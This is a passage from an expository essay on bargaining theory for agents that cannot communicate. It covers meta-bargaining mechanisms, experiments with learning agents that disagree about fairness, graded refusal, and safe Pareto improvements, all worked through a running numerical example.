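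The mechanism thus favours solutions that satisfy independence, because agents who name them don't have to reduce their claims. If A and B could name only solutions that are Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale invariant, by Nash's theorem only the Nash solution would have this advantage. A supporter of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution could object that the mechanism is biased, because A's claim to 7.2 depended on the possibility of getting 12, yet the mechanism treats 7.2 as the most that A could have had. A defender could reply that A gave up the better outcomes by claiming only 7.2. But this is close to Nash's argument for independence, which supporters of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution already reject.

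Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, removes the restriction on which solutions the agents may name. Trockel's game also leads to the Nash solution, and it works for any number of players. Removing the restriction would suit evidential cooperation better, since distant agents cannot stop each other from favouring a solution outside the permitted class.

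Van Damme's mechanism can also waste gains. If A names the Nash solution and B names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A claims only 6 and B only 2.4. The mechanism then removes all better outcomes, although A could have had 7.2 at no loss to B. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, notes that the mechanism is not Pareto optimal and proposes a modified one that avoids this problem and still supports the Nash solution.

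### Mechanisms that favour other solutions

A and B still need to agree on a mechanism, because not every reasonable mechanism leads to the Nash solution. The economist Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's mechanism so that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only equilibrium choice in every problem. Chun's version isn't Pareto optimal either, but *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2003) fixes this without changing which solution the mechanism supports. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, modifies Chun's mechanism differently, so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium choice in every problem.

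Later in 1997, Naeve-Steinweg's *The Averaging Mechanism* proposed a mechanism based on step-by-step bargaining. Each agent does best by naming the dictatorial solution that favours it, whatever solution the other agent names. If both do this, they get the discrete Raiffa solution. In the running example, A's dictatorial solution is (12, 0) and B's is (0, 4). Their average is (6, 2), which becomes the new disagreement point. From there, A could get 8 without making B worse off, and B could get 3 without making A worse off. The average of (8, 2) and (6, 3) is (7, 2.5), which lies on the sloping edge, so the process stops.

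The table shows where each mechanism would lead A and B if both named the solution that the mechanism encourages them to name.

| Mechanism | Solution it supports | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's | Nash | (6, 3) |
| Chun's | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (7.2, 2.4) |
| Naeve-Steinweg's variant of Chun's | Egalitarian | (4, 4) |
| Averaging | Discrete Raiffa | (7, 2.5) |

The agents could also build on what they already agree about. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, analyse a procedure that improves the disagreement point in each round until it approaches a Pareto-optimal outcome. A natural way to improve the point is to guarantee each agent the smaller of its payoffs under the two proposals. If A proposes (7.2, 2.4) and B proposes (6, 3), they agree that A should get at least 6 and B at least 2.4. They can then apply their solutions again,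 with (6, 2.4) as the disagreement point. The outcomes that improve on this point form a triangle, where the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions coincide, so both agents now choose (6.6, 2.7).

This seems fairer than van Damme's mechanism, which makes A give up its whole advantage when the agents name the same two solutions. But guaranteeing each agent the smaller of its payoffs under the two solutions rewards exaggeration. If A names its dictatorial solution and B names the Nash solution, they agree only that A should get at least 6. From (6, 0), the Nash solution is (9, 1.5), so they next agree that A should get at least 9. After many rounds, A has nearly 12 and B has nearly nothing.

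### Procedures and penalties

Economists have found the same sensitivity to procedure in models where people claim payoffs instead of naming solutions. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a negotiation with four stages. Both players state claims. Each then bids a probability of walking away if the other insists on their claim. The lower bidder becomes the leader and proposes a compromise. The other player can accept it or insist on their original claim. If they insist, the talks collapse with the probability the leader bid.

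Suppose the players can revise their claims without limit. They start by claiming as much as possible, which is 12 for A and 4 for B in our example, and both bid 40%. A player who rejects the compromise has a 60% chance of getting the full claim, worth 7.2 to A and 2.4 to B. The leader has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so the result is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Now suppose the players can't revise their claims, and that A claims 7.2 and B claims 3. B would rather insist on 3 than accept 2.4 if the chance of collapse is below 20%. A would rather accept 6 than insist on 7.2 if the chance is above about 17%. B can therefore bid 18%, and A will accept 6. B has the advantage because 6 × 3 is larger than 7.2 × 2.4. Each player can avoid the weaker position by claiming its payoff under the Nash solution, so the players reach that solution. The same negotiation therefore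 supports either solution, depending only on whether the players can revise their claims.

Penalties can matter as much as procedures. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which division a society could sustain as a social norm at the lowest cost. In one example, two people can make a product worth $1, but either could steal it unfinished and sell it for 60 cents. A penalty of 10 cents is enough to deter theft if they have agreed on an even split, but it has to be 30 cents if one of them is due only 30 cents. An even split of the money is therefore the cheapest norm to sustain.

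Other penalties favour other divisions. Suppose anyone who tries to take more than the norm allows has a fixed chance of ending up with nothing. Anyone who takes that risk may as well try to take everything. At (6, 3), A would try for 12 unless the chance of failure was at least 50%. At the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, (7.2, 2.4), a 40% chance is enough to deter both agents. No other division needs less, so this penalty favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Tatur also derives the Nash solution from a suitable penalty. One penalty that works is a chance of failure that rises in proportion to the amount someone tries to take.

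No society punishes A or B for breaking norms, but Tatur's model also covers internalised norms, where the penalty is the anxiety of breaking them. To predict B's behaviour with this model, A would have to know how anxious small and large violations would make B.

### Choosing a mechanism

A and B can't tell each other which solutions they favour, but some mechanisms don't require them to. If both knew that they were using van Damme's mechanism, each could name the Nash solution without knowing what the other would name, and they could then act on (6, 3) without communicating.

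But they would first have to agree on van Damme's mechanism, and each can work out in advance what the alternatives would give it. A prefers Chun's mechanism, which gives it 7.2. B prefers van Damme's, which gives it 3, or better still Naeve-Steinweg's variant, which gives it 4. If A used Chun's mechanism and B used van Damme's, A would act on (7.2, 2.4) and B on (6, 3), just as they would have if they had never considered mechanisms.

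They could look for a higher-level rule for choosing a mechanism, but they might disagree about that rule too, and so on without end. Axioms don't stop this regress. *A mechanism for meta-bargaining problems* (Marco Gil, Peris Ferrando and Subiza Martínez, 1995) proposes another mechanism for people with different ideas of a just outcome, and characterises it by a set of axioms. A and B could use it if both accepted the axioms, but each would need some reason to expect the other to accept them, just as with Nash's axioms.

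People usually avoid the regress because they already share a procedure. Members of a parliament know the voting rules before they know what they will disagree about. Negotiators without a procedure can still talk until one gives in. A and B share no institutions and can't see each other give in.

A and B might find it easier to agree on a mechanism if they expected to face many different problems together. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would favour A in some of them and B in others, so neither would gain much by insisting on it. But in a single problem, each knows which mechanisms favour it.

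### Would further rounds shrink the disagreement?

A regress can be harmless if each level leaves less to disagree about. Diffractor's threat-resistant solution sometimes allows more than one outcome, and Diffractor suggests treating the choice among them as another bargaining problem. If that problem also has several solutions, the players can bargain again. The worst result of each round should be better than the worst of the round before, so the players can raise their disagreement point each time. After ten rounds or so, they would be arguing over very little and could stop. Harsanyi had already made a similar suggestion for games in which his general rule allows several outcomes. Diffractor offers the idea tentatively and has not proved that it works.

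Repeated compromise between two solutions works in some simple cases. Suppose A favours the Nash solution, B favours the egalitarian solution, and both agree to guarantee each agent the smaller of its two proposed payoffs. The proposals are (6, 3) and (4, 4), so the guaranteed payoffs are (4, 3), and A could gain at most 2 more. Applying the two solutions again from there gives (5, 3.5) and about (4.67, 3.67). The guaranteed payoffs rise to about (4.67, 3.5), and A could gain at most a third of a unit more. Each further round divides this possible gain by six, and the guaranteed payoffs approach (4.8, 3.6). Van Damme's mechanism would have got stuck on this pair of solutions.

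But both agents have to apply the same rule in each round. Suppose A favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B favours the Nash solution. If A guarantees the smaller payoffs while B uses van Damme's mechanism, A will act on (6.6, 2.7) and B on (6, 3). These divisions are closer than the ones they started with, (7.2, 2.4) and (6, 3), but they still don't match. If A instead used Chun's mechanism and B used the variant that supports the egalitarian solution, they would act on (7.2, 2.4) and (4, 4), which are further apart than the divisions they started with.

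A defender of repeated rounds could reply that the agents don't need identical rules as long as each is willing to compromise. Suppose that at every level, each agent moves a quarter of the way from its own position towards the other's. A starts out wanting 7.2 for itself, and B wants A to get 6. After one step these figures are 6.9 and 6.3, and after two they are 6.75 and 6.45. The gap halves each time, and both figures approach 6.6. The gap would also shrink if A moved a tenth of the way and B moved a third, but the figures would end up closer to A's original position.

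That difference gives each agent a reason to move as little as possible. If B never moved and A continued to compromise, they would end up at (6, 3), the outcome B wanted. If neither moved, the gap would never close. Unless both agents already accept some rule about how much to concede, each has an incentive to be stubborn, just as each had an incentive to choose convenient axioms.

Each agent also has to know which solution the other started from. Suppose A favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B favours the egalitarian solution, but each wrongly believes that the other favours the Nash solution. If both imagine the agents moving a quarter of the way towards each other at each step, A's calculation approaches (6.6, 2.7) and B's approaches (5, 3.5). Their final divisions are half as far apart as their original ones. More rounds can't bring them closer, because each agent is still calculating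 from a false belief. Negotiators would discover the error as soon as they exchanged proposals.

With many agents, the calculation may be the obstacle. Harsanyi thought that if a game had enough players, they might stay with one outcome because nobody could find another nearby outcome to aim for. That could help people who have already reached an outcome together, but agents who search separately could each stop at a different one.

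Partial convergence may still be useful. Halving the distance between A's and B's divisions helps if they lose only a little when the divisions nearly match, but not if any mismatch leaves both with nothing.

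## What is lost if agents choose different solutions, and can the loss be limited?

Suppose A acts on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B acts on the Nash solution, and neither ever finds out about the difference. How much they lose depends on how their deal works.

### Claims that have to fit together

In the demand game, A would claim 7.2 and B would claim 3. These claims are incompatible, so both would get nothing.

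Now suppose A and B swap views, so that A claims 6 and B claims 2.4. Since 6 + 2 × 2.4 is only 10.8, both get what they asked for. Some value is wasted, because A could have had 7.2 without B getting less, or B could have had 3 without A getting less. But A still gets 83% of the most it would get under either solution, and B gets 80%.

Agents can therefore lose everything or fairly little from the same disagreement. They lose everything when each favours the solution that suits it, as agents biased towards convenient axioms will tend to do.

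An agent that is unsure what the other will claim can protect itself by claiming less. If A thinks B will claim either 2.4 or 3, claiming 6 is safe. Claiming 7.2 is better on average only if A is more than 83% sure that B will claim 2.4. B should claim 3 rather than 2.4 only if it is more than 80% sure that A will claim 6. If neither is that confident, they end up at (6, 2.4). Agents who never interact can do this, because each needs only a rough idea of how likely the other's possible claims are.

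The protection requires agents to give up more as the list of possible solutions grows. If B might follow the egalitarian solution and claim 4, the only completely safe claim for A is 4. If A might follow the utilitarian solution and claim 12, the only safe claim for B is 0.

### Contributions that add up

In evidential cooperation, each agent's help counts whatever the other does, so the loss can grow gradually with the size of the mismatch. All-or-nothing claims are therefore a poor model of it.

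Suppose each agent has one unit of resources to split between the two goals, and that spending z on a goal adds √z to the utility of the agent whose goal it is. Each agent gives its own goal a weight of w and the other's goal a weight of 1 − w. An agent that spends s on its own goal then maximises

w√s + (1 − w)√(1 − s).

At the best split, a small shift of resources in either direction leaves this sum unchanged, which requires √s to be to √(1 − s) as w is to 1 − w. Since s and 1 − s add up to 1,

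√s = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²) and √(1 − s) = (1 − w) / √(w² + (1 − w)²).

Each agent gets √s from its own spending and √(1 − s) from the other's. The two numerators add up to 1, so each agent's total utility is

1 / √(w² + (1 − w)²).

| Weight on own goal | Spent on the other's goal | Each agent's utility | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.414 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 1.387 | 93% |
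| 0.8 | 6% | 1.213 | 51% |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

When w = 0.5, both agents weight the two goals equally and so follow the same rule, but at any higher w each favours its own goal and their rules differ. The loss is very small when w is close to 0.5, and doubling a small departure from 0.5 roughly quadruples it. Even at 0.8, when each agent devotes only 6% of its resources to the other's goal, they keep about half of what they could have gained, because the first units of help do the most good.

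This problem is symmetric, so every symmetric solution gives w = 0.5. The agents could still use different weights if, for example, each believed that its own goal had more supporters.

The loss illustrates Treutlein's theorem that agents who contribute separately must use common weights to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. At w = 0.6, each agent stops helping at a point where giving up one more unit of its own utility would give the other 1.5. If both gave up a little more, both would gain. Treutlein's proof starts from a Pareto-optimal outcome, which maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Since the agents' contributions add up, each contribution must maximise that sum too. On a smooth boundary, each point maximises the weighted sum for only one set of weights, up to scale, so all the agents must have been using those weights.

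If the trade-offs have kinks, different weights can lead to the same action. Suppose A can raise B's utility by 10 for each unit of its own utility it gives up until it finishes some project, and by only 0.1 after that. A would finish the project and then stop whether it weights its own goal at 0.5 or 0.8, so in this case nothing would be lost if the agents disagreed about the exact weights.

Agents who disagree may also differ in how much they favour themselves. If A weights its own goal at 0.8 while B weights the goals equally, A gets 1.68 and B gets 0.95, less than the 1 B would get without cooperating. With B's weights equal, B loses from cooperating whenever A's weight on its own goal is above about 0.77.

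A large population reduces this risk. In Treutlein's model with very many agents, almost all of an agent's utility comes from what the others do, so its result is close to an average over all of them. Suppose that half the supporters of each goal are generous and give their own goal a weight of 0.5, while the other half are stubborn and give it 0.8. Each goal then gets about 1.31 per supporter, which is 76% of the possible gain. The generous agents do as well as the stubborn ones, because stubborn agents elsewhere also serve the generous agents' goals. This depends on stubbornness being equally common among the supporters of both goals, and if it were concentrated among the supporters of one, the supporters of the other would again lose.

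Sometimes a mismatch changes only who gains. In the earlier example where two agents both aimed at (1, 1) but ended up at (2.5, −0.5), the second was worse off than without a deal, but the total was still 2, the most they could reach. Treutlein proves more generally that if agents with separate contributions aim at the same Pareto-optimal outcome, they will reach some Pareto-optimal outcome even if they choose incompatible ways of getting there. If the boundary of the feasible set has no straight stretches, only one combination of contributions leads to the intended outcome, so this mismatch cannot occur.

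### What happened when learning agents disagreed

Stastny and colleagues studied mismatches experimentally in artificial agents that learned to play games. They use "normative disagreement" to mean a difference over which principle to use when choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. They had in mind two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them, then deploy them without agreeing on the principles the systems should follow.

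Two of the four games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for each coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The pair therefore does best if each player takes only coins of its own colour.

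The remaining two games each have several reasonable ways to cooperate. One repeats the earlier choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2). The other is a new version of the Coin Game. The players can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one of them benefits more from it. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the largest total, but under a principle that also takes equality into account, the player who benefits less can sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

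The agents used one of two learning methods. The first was a form of tit-for-tat. The researchers gave it a welfare function, a formula for ranking outcomes for the pair, which was either the total reward or the total minus a penalty for inequality. Each agent learned one policy that maximised this function and another that minimised the opponent's reward, and it switched to the second when the opponent seemed to defect. The other method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare function. Each agent takes into account how changes in its own behaviour will affect what the other learns.

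Stastny and colleagues compared self-play, in which an agent plays with the partner it trained with, with cross-play, in which it plays with an agent from a separate training run. A pair scored 1 if it maximized at least one of the welfare functions, and 0 if cooperation failed completely.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the two games with several reasonable outcomes, cross-play was slightly worse than self-play when both agents had the same welfare function, and much worse when they had different ones. LOLA agents had the same problem in the repeated choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), even though they had not been given any principle for choosing an outcome. Some pairs had learned to choose (4, 1) and others (2, 2), so agents from different pairs failed to coordinate.

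The table gives the scores for tit-for-tat agents in the new coin game. Each row is a type of agent in one role, and each column is a type of agent in the other role.

| | Total only | Inequality-averse only | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents had different welfare functions, they scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably for the same reason that claims of 7.2 and 3 clashed while claims of 6 and 2.4 did not. If the player who benefits more from the Cooperation coin cares only about the total, and the other wants more equality, each follows the principle that suits it. If they exchange principles, neither asks for much that the other would refuse. The tit-for-tat agents also made the conflict worse by punishing some of an opponent's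 moves as defection when the opponent was only following a different impartial principle.

This evidence is limited, partly because the researchers discarded runs in which agents trained to maximise the total in the repeated choice learned the more equal outcome instead. They also labelled the LOLA agents according to the outcomes the agents had already reached. In the new coin game nearly all of these outcomes were close to equal, and agents with different labels did only slightly worse together than agents with the same label. The agents were small and trained on a single game, so their failures are weak evidence about agents that can reason about each other's principles. But the tit-for-tat agents had an advantage over A and B, because they knew each other's rewards exactly.

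### Agents that can switch principles

The last row and column of the table are for agents that accept more than one principle. Such an agent starts with one of the welfare functions it accepts. If it notices that the opponent is following a different one, it picks again from those it accepts, and it punishes the opponent only if the opponent's behavior still looks like defection. In the repeated choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), cooperation failed only between agents that accepted no principle in common. In the new coin game, making just one agent flexible in this way raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

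This works only if the agents interact repeatedly. If both accept the same two principles and pick one at random in each round until they match, the chance that they have not matched after ten rounds is about one in a thousand. A and B get only one pick, so they would have a one in two chance of matching. They would do better to predict which principle the other will pick, but that is the original problem.

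Flexible agents are also easy to exploit. An agent that accepts both principles will follow the inequality-averse one whenever its opponent accepts nothing else, so each agent has a reason to accept only the principle it prefers. Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can avoid this completely. In the running example, the Nash division is stable only if neither agent can gain by departing from it alone. So if B does its part of the Nash division while A acts on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A can't get more than 6. The same reasoning applied to the Kalai-Smorodinsky division shows that B can't get more than 2.4. Agents with policies that are stable in this sense can therefore do no better than (6, 2.4) when each insists on the solution it prefers. To do better, at least one of them would have to reward the other for insisting.

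Agents that choose different solutions can do much worse. Stastny and colleagues also prove that in some repeated games, agents with different principles can end up punishing each other forever, even though each agent's policy would be optimal by its own principle if both agents followed it. Switching principles wouldn't help if the agents disagreed about something else, such as which outcomes are feasible.

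### Graded refusal

An agent can try to cooperate partly without rewarding excessive demands. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes two players who can read each other's source code and will play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get (12, 12) if both always cooperate and (8, 8) if both always defect. Suppose the first player considers (12, 12) fair, but the second will agree only to a deal worth (9, 14). If the first player accepts, everyone who can read its code will offer it the same bad deal. A compromise near (11, 13) also rewards the second player for having an idea of fairness that favors itself.

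An outcome of (10, 11), by contrast, gives the second player less than the 12 it would have got from the deal the first player considers fair, so it has gained nothing by holding out. Both players still do better than at (8, 8). Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would in a fair one. This lets two agents who honestly disagree about fairness still cooperate to some extent.

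Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, applies the idea to a game in which one person proposes how to divide $10 and the other can only accept or refuse. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who considers an even split fair always accepts $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

An offer of $4 leaves $6 for the proposer. The responder accepts it with about 83% probability, just under 5/6, so the proposer can expect slightly less than $5 and the responder about $3.30. With an exponent of exactly 1, the proposer would expect $5 whatever the offer. The extra 0.01 makes low offers slightly worse for the proposer than fair ones. Refusing every offer below $5 would also deter low offers, but then two people whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would get nothing. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a later post about the same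 rule, quotes Yudkowsky as adding that a low offer may be an honest mistake.

People also tend to refuse low offers often enough to make them unprofitable. Yudkowsky reports an experiment in which responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 45% of $3 offers. A proposer could therefore expect $4.80 from offering $5, $4.74 from offering $4, and only $3.15 from offering $3. People refused low offers more often than they would under the formula, and Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense if some responders are too accommodating. Suppose most people have a 70% chance of accepting $3, which gives the proposer an expected $4.90, but some have a 90% chance, which gives the proposer $6.30. If more than one person in fourteen is this accommodating, a proposer can expect more from offering a stranger $3 than from offering $5. The others then have to refuse more often to remove the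 incentive.

How strongly to refuse thus depends on who else is in the population, which A and B would have to guess.

In the running example, the rule loses some of the gains, but both agents still do much better than (0, 0). Suppose B proposes (6, 3) while A considers (7.2, 2.4) fair. A should accept with a probability just under 80%, so that B expects slightly less than 2.4. A then expects about 4.8. If A proposes (7.2, 2.4) instead, B should accept with a probability just under 5/6, so A expects about 6 and B about 2.

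Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky's 2013 post, suggested giving each agent the share that the other considers fair for it. When each favours the solution that suits it, this leads to (6, 2.4), which is at least as good for both agents, whichever of them would have made the proposal. Neither agent can gain by changing its idea of fairness, because that idea determines only what the other gets. But an agent also loses nothing by assigning the other a smaller share, so it could threaten to do so, or do so out of spite. Another commenter therefore preferred Yudkowsky's rule, under which even a tiny penalty gives each agent a reason to treat the other well.

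Some loss may be unavoidable. Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome while giving agents no incentive to lie about their utility functions. Graded refusal, Yudkowsky's response to this proof, gives up some efficiency to improve the incentives. It also assumes the agent already has an idea of fairness, so it doesn't help the agent choose between the Nash solution and the others.

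If contributions add up, an agent can partly withhold cooperation without using a lottery. In the square-root model, B got only 0.95 when it weighted the goals equally and A favoured its own. If B foresees this, it can cut its spending on A's goal from 50% of its resources to just under 20%. A then gets slightly less than 1.414, its utility when both agents weight the goals equally, so it gains nothing by favouring itself. B gets about 1.14, which is better than not cooperating.

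But B can respond this way only if it can predict A's weights, and the response deters A only if A can predict it. If A can't, the response still protects B. The 2016 analysis assumes the players have common knowledge of each other's algorithms. Agents in acausal trade might come close to that by simulating each other, but participants in evidential cooperation know only that they reason in somewhat similar ways.

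Whether an agent follows the rule may also depend on its decision theory. In Yudkowsky's analysis, an evidential decision theorist who has received an offer of $1 will accept it, because refusing is no longer evidence about what the proposer will offer. Yudkowsky instead has the responder choose a policy for every possible offer, taking into account that the proposer may have predicted it. A and B don't have this problem because neither receives an offer, so each decides while still uncertain about the other's choice.

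### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents might also agree to make failure less harmful without settling how to divide the gains. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called such an arrangement a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change to the agents' strategies that leaves every agent at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war, without agreeing on who deserves it.

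*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies games played by computer programs that can read each other's code. In its main example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their principals. The three possible slots are worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) to the principals, and there is no meeting unless both assistants choose the same slot. If each assistant expects the other to give way, the first insists on slot 1 and the second on slot 2, so both principals get nothing.

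A program can avoid this by renegotiating. It first works out what both programs would do by default. If the result would be inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out that improvement. Otherwise it keeps to its default. The assistants could still insist on their favourite slots by default, but switch to slot 3 if those defaults would clash. Each principal would then get 1 instead of 0, and neither assistant would have to give way to the other.

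Agents may still disagree about which improvement to make. To reduce this problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable improvements. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. A program's set can depend on which program it faces, because an outcome that would make a deal possible with one opponent might replace a better deal with another.

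Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player provably has no reason to refuse improvements up to a minimum that gives each player the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling game, this minimum is (1, 1). In the running example, A gets at least 4 in every Pareto-optimal outcome, while B may get 0, so the minimum is (4, 0). These payoffs are also the claims that were safe against every possible solution in the demand game.

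To see how the agents would reach that point, suppose their claims clash and leave them at (0, 0). A can add to its set every outcome that gives A at least 4 and B nothing. B can add every outcome that gives A exactly 4 and B anything from 0 to 4. The only outcome in both sets is (4, 0). Neither addition offers the other agent more than its guaranteed minimum, so neither agent gains a reason to bargain harder. If A also accepted (6, 3), B might drop outcomes that A prefers, such as (7.2, 2.4), from its set.

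The guarantee is very uneven for A and B, since B gets nothing. It would be much better if the agents had already narrowed down the possible divisions. If both accepted only those between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the lowest payoffs would be 6 for A and 2.4 for B, and the same reasoning would guarantee those amounts. Agreement on some of the axioms can therefore limit the loss even if it doesn't single out a solution.

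Further rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily raise the guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players who must make some improvement in every round can still finish only slightly above the minimum. This can happen if each player offers as little as possible because they expect the other to concede almost everything in the last round, but neither does.

The result also assumes that each player is certain the others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for accepting more outcomes, and that players accept additional outcomes when doing so makes no difference to what they expect to get. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) lists the assumptions about beliefs among the open problems, along with the assumptions that players commit simultaneously and that each can verify what the other's program would have done in other circumstances.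 He also thinks the procedure for renegotiating with sets needs revision, because the current version offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

Making failure less harmful can also make it more likely. An agent that would have demanded 50% of some resource might demand 60% if it knows a clash will no longer be a disaster. DiGiovanni calls this a moral hazard, and expects others to take part only if they can be confident that doing so won't lead to higher demands. One possible safeguard is for an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other takes part. A stricter one is to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other would not take part. Demanding 60% in either case would meet the first condition but not the second, which would require the agent in the example to demand 50%.

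Agents can sometimes achieve safe Pareto improvements without reading each other's code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. They find efficient ways to determine whether such an improvement exists in some cases, and prove that this is computationally hard in others.

A and B can't verify anything afterwards. The programs renegotiate without exchanging any messages beyond their code, so A and B could in principle do the same if each could work out the other's full decision procedure from a distance. Each would have to predict the other's default choice, the improvements it would accept, and how it would have responded to different programs. Participants in evidential cooperation know far too little about each other for this. They would not know whether their default choices clashed, so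 they couldn't tell when to use the fallback. They could decide in advance to claim less or to favour their own goals less, as in the two models at the start of this section, but they would have to do so whether or not they disagreed.
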